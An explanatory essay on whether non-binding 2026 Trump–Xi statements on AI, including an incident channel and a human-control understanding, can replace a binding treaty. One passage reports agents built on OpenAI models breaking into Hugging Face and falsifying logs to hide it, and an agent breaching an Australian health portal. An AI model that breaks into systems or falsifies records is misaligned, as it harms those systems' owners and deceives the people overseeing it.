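# Whether a Non-Binding Signal of Cooperation Can Replace a Binding US–China Agreement on AI

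## Leaders' statements, binding agreements and verification

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the presidents of the United States and China, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for artificial intelligence, and agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two men had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). None of this is a treaty, so the question is whether such public statements can replace a binding agreement on AI, or might even matter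 more than one.

The question concerns the US and China mainly because their companies lead in AI. American companies make the most capable models and Chinese companies are their closest rivals, so limiting only one country would give the other the lead, and a deal between any other two countries would not cover most frontier development. The two countries compete openly, and in the same interview Bessent said the US would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. No one else can force either country to keep a promise, since both hold a veto in the UN Security Council.

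### What makes an agreement binding

The usual starting point is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a memorandum or an exchange of letters can be a treaty. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, they cannot use their domestic law to justify failing to do so. The United States never ratified the Convention, but *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) notes that American courts and the executive branch generally accept it as a guide to customary law on many points.

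A political commitment is a promise meant to guide governments' conduct without creating a legal obligation. The parties' intent distinguishes it from a treaty. *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the State Department's test and gives the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as its standard example of a political document. In that act, 35 countries made Cold War promises on borders, human rights and cooperation. Vague wording usually suggests that the parties did not mean to bind themselves, though not always. Articles 55 and 56 of the UN Charter are very general but still count as binding because the parties intended them to be.

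Trump and Xi had the authority to make a binding agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, a head of state needs no special credentials to conclude a treaty (Article 7), states may express their consent by any means they agree on (Article 11), and an unwritten agreement may have legal force (Article 3). The two presidents could therefore, in principle, have bound their countries orally. Both would have had to intend this, and nothing in the public accounts of the 2026 meetings suggests that they did. The September outcomes come from a White House fact sheet, which is a readout, one government's own account of a meeting. Governments that want to create an obligation normally begin by agreeing on a text, but the two sides described Shenzhen differently. Bessent spoke of humans in military decisions, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi spoke more broadly of keeping AI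 under human control.

### Three American routes, and the way out of each

*International Agreements (Part I)* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) describes three ways an American president can make an international commitment. The first is a treaty, which in American law means an agreement that two-thirds of the senators present approve and the president then ratifies. International law uses the term more broadly. Treaties make up less than 7 percent of the international agreements that the US has concluded since the Second World War era. Nearly all the rest are executive agreements, which are equally binding under international law but do not go to the Senate for that vote. Most of them rest on a statute authorising the president to make a certain type of agreement; others rest on an earlier treaty, or on the president's constitutional powers alone ("sole" executive agreements). The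 third way is a non-binding instrument, which presidents claim the power to make without Congress's approval. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that claim.

*Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, a commentary from the American Law Institute's ALI Adviser, calls it "unclear and contested" which binding agreements must go to the Senate. The rules for weapons are somewhat clearer. The U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* provision bars action under any Act if that action would "obligate" the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, unless the president uses the treaty process or Congress passes a further law. The Senate has gone further, Mulligan recounts, declaring when it approved several arms control treaties that it would consider such limits only as treaties. A binding pact on what the US military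 may do with AI would therefore probably need 67 votes in a full Senate, or at least an Act of Congress. A binding pact on exchanging incident reports might well need neither. A political commitment, however sweeping, creates no legal obligation and so seems to fall outside the provision.

That freedom has long bothered Congress. In 1969 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained of "commitment by accretion", in which presidents repeat a friendly declaration until the country feels honour-bound by something nobody voted on. The same reasoning suggests that leaders' statements can acquire weight. For decades Congress had no general right to see non-binding texts. Under a 2022 change in the law, which a rule from the State Department (2023) put into effect, the department must send Congress any "qualifying" non-binding instrument and publish most of them. An instrument qualifies if it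 could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) gives examples of both kinds. The department reported the memorandum that the US signed with Iran in Islamabad in June 2026 and a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI. After a senator's request in April 2025, it handed over diplomatic notes with El Salvador on detaining people whom the US had removed.

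A leaders' understanding on AI would fall into gaps in the rule. The rule does not cover instruments that rest on the legal authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Officials will usually not submit a document that records the general outcomes of a meeting between senior figures if they publish it within 30 days, and a summit fact sheet looks like a clear case. The statute requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service finds no explicit duty to write down non-binding oral promises. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is accurate, Congress may have no document to request.

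Getting out is easier than getting in, whichever route a president has used.

| Route | Who must approve in the US | Binding under international law? | How a president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Yes | In practice alone; the courts have never settled whether this is lawful |
| Executive agreement authorised by Congress | Both houses, often years in advance | Yes | Alone, according to the Justice Department, unless the statute limits it; some scholars disagree |
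| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | Alone |
| Non-binding instrument | The president | No | Alone |

The Constitution has no clause on leaving treaties. In the nineteenth century Congress and the president usually shared the decision, but during the twentieth presidents came to act alone. When senators and other members of Congress sued Jimmy Carter for leaving the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who was right. By 2020 the Justice Department was arguing that Congress could not even impose a notice period. In January 2026 Trump announced that the US would leave the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, expect the exit to stand. They class the Paris climate agreement as a sole executive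 agreement. Obama joined it, Trump left, Biden rejoined and Trump left again.

A Senate vote therefore does not prevent a later president from withdrawing. A binding agreement does reliably make withdrawal slower and more formal. A country that leaves the climate convention remains a party for a year after it gives notice and must still meet its obligations to the other parties during that year, whereas a president can drop a political commitment immediately.

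### How China concludes treaties

China's written procedure looks stricter. The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), the country's law on concluding treaties, puts the State Council, China's cabinet, in charge of negotiation. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, then decides whether to ratify political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law, and the president ratifies accordingly. Some lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval, and routine ones need only be filed. Since January 2023, officials have also had to report any treaty that touches vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding it, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022).

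Chinese officials must follow the same steps to leave a treaty as to conclude it. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, has proposed a similar "mirror image rule" for the United States, but no court has yet accepted it. American procedure makes it difficult to join a treaty but very easy to leave one. Chinese procedure probably does little to stop a determined leader from doing either. Xi leads the party as well as the state, and the Standing Committee is very unlikely to reject a treaty he wants or keep China in one he wants to leave. A summit statement requires none of these steps in either country, which is a large part of its appeal.

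### Four properties that people run together

When people call a promise "non-binding", they often mean that it is weak in several ways, which are useful to distinguish.

Whether a promise is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create a legal obligation. It is precise if an outsider could tell from the text what would count as a breach. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding is imprecise. He said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" but did not distinguish major actions from minor ones, and his word "involved" could describe an officer who studies each target or one who only switches the system on. Promises also differ in verification, which is how one party checks whether the other is complying, and in how easy they are to leave. Ease of leaving depends on notice periods and domestic procedure, and perhaps more on the consequences for the government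 that leaves.

Precision, verification and legal force can come in almost any combination. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, the United States and five other powers set a numerical cap on uranium enrichment and let international inspectors check it. The deal was very precise and closely verified, but it was only a political commitment. Lawyers whom Mulligan cites pointed out at the time that a president could therefore end American participation alone, and Trump did so in 2018.

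The 2026 statements on AI are non-binding, vague, unverified and easy to drop. A nuclear arms treaty, for example, differs on at least the first three counts, so if it works better, the reason may be its inspections and have little to do with its legal form. Scholars have tried to separate these effects by studying large numbers of agreements.

### Five jobs an agreement may do

Legal form, precision, verification and exit terms are features of a document, distinct from the five things governments want from an agreement.

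1. **State a shared aim.** Each government lets the other, and everyone else, know what it is trying to bring about or prevent.
2. **Direct each side's own officials.** Officers, regulators and negotiators learn what their leader now wants from them, ideally in enough detail to act on.
3. **Make promises believable.** Each side needs some reason to expect the other to keep its word on the day when breaking it would pay. Game theorists have studied when a promise that costs nothing can supply such a reason.
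4. **Reveal violations.** If one side cheats, the other finds out, and early enough for the knowledge to be of use.
5. **Outlast the leaders who made it.** Trump's term ends in January 2029, and dangerous AI systems will not become safe on that date.

A statement by two presidents can do the first job. It may also do the second rather well, because officials in both capitals pay close attention to what their leader has just said in public. It can do so within days, whereas a treaty may sit in the Senate for years. The other three jobs look harder for a statement to do, but a binding text does not do them automatically either. A treaty without inspection can leave violations hidden, and the climate convention did not keep the United States in once a president wanted to leave.

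A leaders' statement can replace a binding agreement only if it does all the jobs that a given risk requires. One risk is that a country's AI system does something alarming by accident and the other country takes it for an attack. Both governments want to avoid that outcome and neither gains much by cheating, so a shared aim and officials who know whom to call may be nearly enough. By contrast, a mutual promise not to train models above some level of capability needs all five jobs done, because a government that secretly broke it could gain a great deal, the other would need to find out in time, and the limit would have to hold under presidents who had never met.

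## What American and Chinese leaders have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

AI first featured among the results of a US–China summit in November 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping at an estate in Woodside, California. They issued no joint statement. The White House said the two had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments, and the Chinese government listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the summit's results. Neither government published a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, which some newspapers had predicted.

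American and Chinese officials held a one-day meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government again gave its own account. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi went further at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both readouts contained nearly the same sentence, in which the leaders affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. The nuclear commitment changed little for the US, since the Biden administration had already adopted much the same rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but Xi had not publicly agreed to it before. The sentence is probably still the most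 specific thing about AI that both governments have put in writing. However, it leaves room for software to all but settle the decision, for example by warning a president of incoming missiles, while a human formally keeps control. Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance, and Biden left office nine weeks later.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Around that time, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, and that he did not think they would be talking if China were ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he wanted to start from "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world". He seems to have wanted other countries to adopt an American standard rather than negotiate a shared one.

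On the flight home, reporters asked Trump which guardrails he and Xi had discussed. He replied, "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", and added that the two had "talked about possibly working together" on them. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that they had signed nothing on AI, though some news aggregators reported a pact. Officials said privately that the governments were considering regular talks on AI risk, but the governments had not set a schedule or formed a working group.

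By July, a slightly more definite account had appeared. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed in Beijing to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington a better view of China's advances and vulnerabilities. Even by that account, the Beijing summit produced about as much on AI as the Woodside summit had. It produced more on trade, where the presidents chartered two standing bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to The Korea Times.

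### Washington, September 2026

In September the two governments finally published matching texts, which their trade negotiators had worked out in the days before. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met Bessent in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's report, published as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry later said, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, that the two sides had placed the AI dialogue inside their existing trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge, and had already held its first session.

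After the presidents met on 24 September, the White House said the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". It said the next exchange would take place by November 2026 and that the countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry listed the same three elements in the same order, according to *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, a report in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. Of the three 2026 summits, this is the only one at which both governments published the same specific outcomes on AI.

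The two governments differed on what to call the technology. The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", and Trump posted that Xi "seemed to like" the name. When asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" but kept writing "artificial intelligence", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* recounts. The name itself matters little, but the episode is a reason to read readouts with caution, because one government may report an agreement where the other meant only to be polite.

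The decision to put the Dialogue under the trade negotiators probably matters more. Bessent and He meet often and report to people who can make decisions, which was not obviously true of the Geneva delegations. But neither man commands military forces or regulates AI companies. The arrangement also ties AI safety to the trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, so the Dialogue could well end if the trade talks collapse.

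Xi said at the White House that China and the US, as major AI powers, had the ability and responsibility to develop and manage the technology well. Trump was less keen on managing it. He said he was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao reported that he told a Washington audience on 29 September that he did not want to govern AI together with Xi, because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

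Within a week of the summit, the American side had ruled out most of what a more ambitious agreement might contain. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He reasoned that China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

### What the incident channel still lacks

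The incident channel was the most practical result of the Washington summit, but the two governments have published almost nothing about how it would work. Before the summit, Stan notes, the US had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The White House fact sheet omits even that loose definition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Bessent spoke in November of prompt warnings about "serious incidents". He still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

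Some people on the Chinese side have asked the same questions in public. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to the state broadcaster CCTV, published an article that drew on conversations with Chinese negotiators and was reprinted as Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It set out what the November session needed to settle:

- which incidents a government must report
- how quickly it must do so
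- what information it must share
- what should follow if it stays silent

The article also called for a common definition of "major risk" and argued that the channel could not remain a verbal agreement. Although it did not ask for a treaty, it suggests that at least some Chinese officials think the leaders' endorsement is not enough for this purpose. The American side had not published its own agenda by then, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*.

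American specialists who spoke to VOA differed on the trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested one likely case was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought anything involving nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

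Two recent incidents show why the choice of trigger matters. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's trigger would probably require the US to tell China about the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face is an American company. Chan's might not, unless the damage was severe. The Australian breach seems to fall outside Triolo's trigger because it happened in a third country, although Chinese officials would presumably want to know about it.

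Triolo also said that both countries would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments, because a government can pass on only what it knows. Only then could the two countries agree on a threshold for telling each other, and they would need technical staff to judge whether a case met it. He thought the channel could be useful even when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. This seems right, particularly for cautious governments, because a useful warning about how an agent escaped may also reveal how it works or where a company's defences are weak.

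An incident channel deals with failures after they happen. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, argues that the Dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent moved some way in that direction on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026), though the exchange would not oblige anyone to adopt them.

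### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua, as relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Chinese readout also included a pledge to cooperate more on AI. The American government had not yet published its account of the meeting when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

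Bessent made the claim about military decisions a day later, in an interview with CNBC, and VOA confirmed the following week that no written statement released after the talks had included it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is narrower because it would cover only the launch of a major operation.

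Xi's sentence is compatible with either version, but it does not mention armed forces. He could have been thinking of AI systems that escape their developers' control, which is a different problem from a general delegating too much to them. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting named no limits on military systems. The public record does not settle whether Xi agreed to Bessent's rule in the meeting and his officials left it out, or whether Bessent turned a general remark into a specific agreement, much as the White House may have done with "super intelligence".

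Bessent's rule covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it compares poorly with Lima, where both governments published the words. Leaders were able to agree on a text in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin there, and the three issued a joint statement on subjects including nuclear risk reduction and United Nations reform, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The newspaper does not list AI among the subjects.

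A clearer rule would be useful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. He said that without defined limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations.

### The chip rule and China's response

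On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Export controls had limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, but they could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. The new rule was meant to stop this. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, and Bessent said they were ordering few.

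China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. The summit did not soften the commerce ministry's view. On 1 December its spokesperson said the US was trying to suppress the development of Chinese AI, according to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* (2026). The Straits Times reported that the Treasury and the State Department had helped draft the latest restrictions, so the department that leads the American side of the AI Dialogue also helped write the rule that China most resents.

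I think the friendly statements were partly empty, because there was little either government could have done that would have broken a promise. Nobody had promised to relax chip controls or slow down AI development, so Trump broke no promise when he refused to slow it. Bessent said that the competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions. In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

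China has so far held back in at least one area where it could hurt the US. It extended its suspension of some limits on rare earth exports until January, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The two presidents' relationship may have helped, but both countries also have plenty to lose from another trade war, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

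### The November deadline and the Miami summit

The September texts contained one promise that outsiders could check, which was to hold the next session of the Dialogue by the end of November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had scheduled the session for 27 November. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place.

The exchange may have taken place with little publicity, since Xinhua gave the New York talks only one sentence. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen might also count, because The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's phrase "next exchange" as referring to that meeting. Expectations were low in any case. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, had told VOA that the realistic goal was to begin talking about how each country saw the risks. If the two sides did let the deadline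 pass, neither has faced any visible consequences.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. It is unknown whether they will say anything new about AI. Tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, are likely to take up much of their time. The US has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress would more likely come from the two presidents' meeting than from the summit's official business.

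### Which of the five jobs the statements have done

Both governments have said publicly that humans should control AI and that each should warn the other when something goes badly wrong. This shared aim is specific for nuclear weapons but vague for almost everything else.

The leaders have also given their officials some direction. Bessent said he had begun the Dialogue "at President Trump's direction", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and in China approval from the top matters at least as much. Leaders' agreements also guide talks outside AI. When defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, they talked about how to carry out what the presidents had agreed, according to the Chinese defence ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But a leader's instruction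 has less effect when his own officials disagree. The two militaries have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which Beijing disclosed after the September summit. The Korea Times reported in December that differing views within the US administration had slowed it.

The statements have done much less to make promises believable. Neither president has given up anything on AI that he would have wanted to keep, so the statements offer little evidence of what either would do if restraint required a real sacrifice. The statements have also done nothing so far to reveal violations. The incident channel might eventually help, but it would depend on each government reporting its own failures. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding.

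It is too early to know whether the 2026 statements will outlast the two leaders who made them. The record from Biden's term is mixed. The idea of human control survived the change of president and returned in a broader form, but the talks that Biden and Xi set up at Woodside ended after a single day in Geneva. Neither government withdrew from the talks, but officials never held a second round.

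## What a leaders' endorsement can change inside each government

A leader who endorses cooperation with a rival also gives permission to his own officials, companies and scientists, many of whom are unsure whether they may talk to the other side. Jeffrey Ding, who studies US–China competition in AI at George Washington University, thinks this permission may be the most important thing a summit can produce. Before the Beijing summit, he said the two countries only had to send a signal that "this is a space where Chinese and US stakeholders can ..." He did not think they needed "a comprehensive, binding bilateral pact". His comments appeared in a New York Times article that News Times also ran as *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?* (2026).

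Ding says a binding pact is unnecessary. The claim that a signal could matter more than a pact goes further. It also assumes that the decisions that make AI safer happen mainly inside each country, and that the people making them would decide better if they could talk to their counterparts.

Some writers who sound like Ding say only that a leaders' signal could help further cooperation, not that it would be enough. Jinghan Zeng, an expert quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, suggested that the presidents could "commit to some rhetorical signal" as a basis for further cooperation. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the talks for the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, says that leaders' signals give officials "top-cover for practical engagement" and hopes that more ambitious arrangements will follow.

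Ding's argument is much more persuasive because contact had become so risky by the spring of 2026. The organisers of NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, said they would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions, including several large Chinese ones. They backed down, but many Chinese scholars said they would boycott the conference anyway. When Senator Bernie Sanders brought Chinese and American researchers to a public forum in Washington, Bessent wrote that Sanders should not be "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate ...". Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai said that many Chinese scholars, especially in security and defence, saw American safety proposals as a trap to slow China down.

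By the middle of May, Bessent was himself promising to "set up a protocol" with China, and he now runs the American side of the Dialogue. This is probably the best evidence that a president's approval changes what officials do. It is not conclusive, because Bessent may have objected to a senator holding such talks rather than to the talks themselves.

### From a statement to a safety rule

For a president's endorsement to make AI systems safer, ministries and laboratories have to learn that contact is allowed, a lead agency has to take charge, and technical staff have to meet. Regulators or developers then have to change what they do.

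Permission from the top probably matters more in China. The South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden summit hit pause on troubled US-China relations, delivering some modest deals* described the meetings around the 2023 summit as reopening blocked political channels, especially on the Chinese side. Still, some prominent Chinese figures have spoken up without waiting for a summit. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, publicly urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February 2026, three months before Trump arrived in Beijing.

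China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to start government talks on AI. The White House had not announced anything by then, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. American officials therefore had to rely on television interviews. In one, Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to put on "when we are competing with each other". In September he agreed to the incident channel and then, according to CBS News, told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that the company was allowed to talk to the Chinese but not to share useful information with them.

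An American president also cannot give permission on behalf of Congress. Among the senators who spoke to Semafor, Republican James Lankford supported the administration's approach, while Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China could be trusted and said the two countries were "more competing than cooperating".

Choosing a lead agency is the step that has gone best. Before the Beijing summit, an American official said only that the government wanted to "open up a conversation" and see whether to establish a channel, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). By late September, Bessent and He Lifeng were in charge and had held a session. Two economic officials probably would not have taken up AI safety without their leaders' approval.

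There is much less evidence of the later steps. It is unclear whether technical staff have begun to meet regularly, and the existing safety rules seem to have other causes. Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models on 2 June, less than three weeks after the summit. But his administration had already become worried in April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Chinese regulators last updated their main AI safety framework in September 2025, well before the summit. No public evidence shows that a leaders' statement has yet led either country to adopt a safety rule.

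### The agencies that would have to act

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the difficulty of the later steps to an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who know how to test frontier models are mostly not the people with the power to make decisions. A serious process would need technical evaluation, national security review, attention to industrial policy, diplomacy and access to the top leadership, and no agency in either country combines all five.

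| Body | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Bessent's closeness to Trump and his lead in the Dialogue | A traditional role in AI policy, and enough staff |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department | The US government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models | Power to license a model or stop its release |
| US National Security Agency | Cyber expertise and great influence in Washington | An obvious place in early talks, since it is an intelligence agency |
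| Chinese foreign ministry | The lead in international talks on AI | Technical capacity, and the rank to direct other bodies |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Control over which generative AI services may operate, and a short route to the top leadership | A specialised unit for frontier-model risk |
| National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency | Growing influence over AI policy | Technical expertise, and a focus on frontier safety |
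| China AI Safety and Development Association | A network of China's leading safety institutes | Official authority, and a testing programme of its own |

Technical staff are vulnerable to political pressure, as recent events at CAISI show. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others voluntarily let the centre evaluate their models. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order. If having worked for an American company can get someone forced out of CAISI, a president's warm words about Xi may not reassure staff who have to meet Chinese researchers.

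On the Chinese side, He Lifeng oversees finance and trade negotiations and has allies in the planning agency, but other senior leaders supervise technology policy and the internet regulator. The armed forces follow AI through their own channel. Approval from the top also doesn't end arguments lower down. Lizzi Lee, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, describes how China deliberately slowed purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, even after Washington allowed some sales, while "security hawks" and "development boosters" argued over whether China should depend on them.

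The Asia Society concludes that without capable agencies, "leader-level endorsement produces a channel rather than a process". Its main example is the 2024 Geneva meeting, which it says led nowhere primarily because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the channel. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, remembers that the Americans did bring technical experts, but the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted to talk about export controls. On either account, the two delegations could not have shared what they knew about testing models, despite the leaders' earlier endorsement at Woodside.

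The Asia Society partly accepts that regular talks might still push both governments to build the capacity they lack, for example by making China choose a few institutes to do its official testing. That would make the endorsement useful even if the first few meetings achieved little. But the Asia Society estimates that it would take at least a year or two, and Trump has about two years left in office.

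### AI safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) also starts from the fact that the important agencies are domestic, but he draws a more hopeful conclusion. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. He argues that "the most impactful decisions will be made within the two countries, not between them", and he would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

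He thinks it matters far more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things. This is partly because the world's best AI scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it becomes more powerful.

Talks would help with that in two ways. Experts could exchange methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Sharing these methods is risky because knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to build it. Sheehan would weigh how much each method improves safety against how much it improves capability. He thinks one that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is probably worth giving even to an adversary. Where sharing a method is too risky, officials could discuss testing in more general terms. He also expects the US to learn from China,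 which has spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing. He thinks Americans could borrow parts of it without the censorship.

Talks would also let each government see what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume that it has none and is racing ahead. Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but he thinks dialogue often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. He considers trust in the other side's intentions unrealistic, so he wants confidence in its understanding instead.

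This approach requires very little from a leaders' statement. If neither government promises anything, neither has to worry about being cheated. The approach suits risks that each country has its own reasons to reduce, and China seems to have some. Lee reports a fear in Beijing that American companies will develop powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave its networks exposed.

A leaders' endorsement works less well where safety measures would make a country lose its lead. On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. An official who reasons like that will not act without a credible promise from China, which Sheehan's approach does not try to get. Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough and says that the two countries would then have to adapt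 quickly.

### How much to ask of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, propose even less than Sheehan. They want technical experts to compare methods for a short list of problems, without aiming at a treaty "or even shared norms": cyberattacks, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a possible model because, they say, each government already wanted humans to keep control, and the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. If that is right, the most specific thing the US and China have said together about AI did not restrain either of them.

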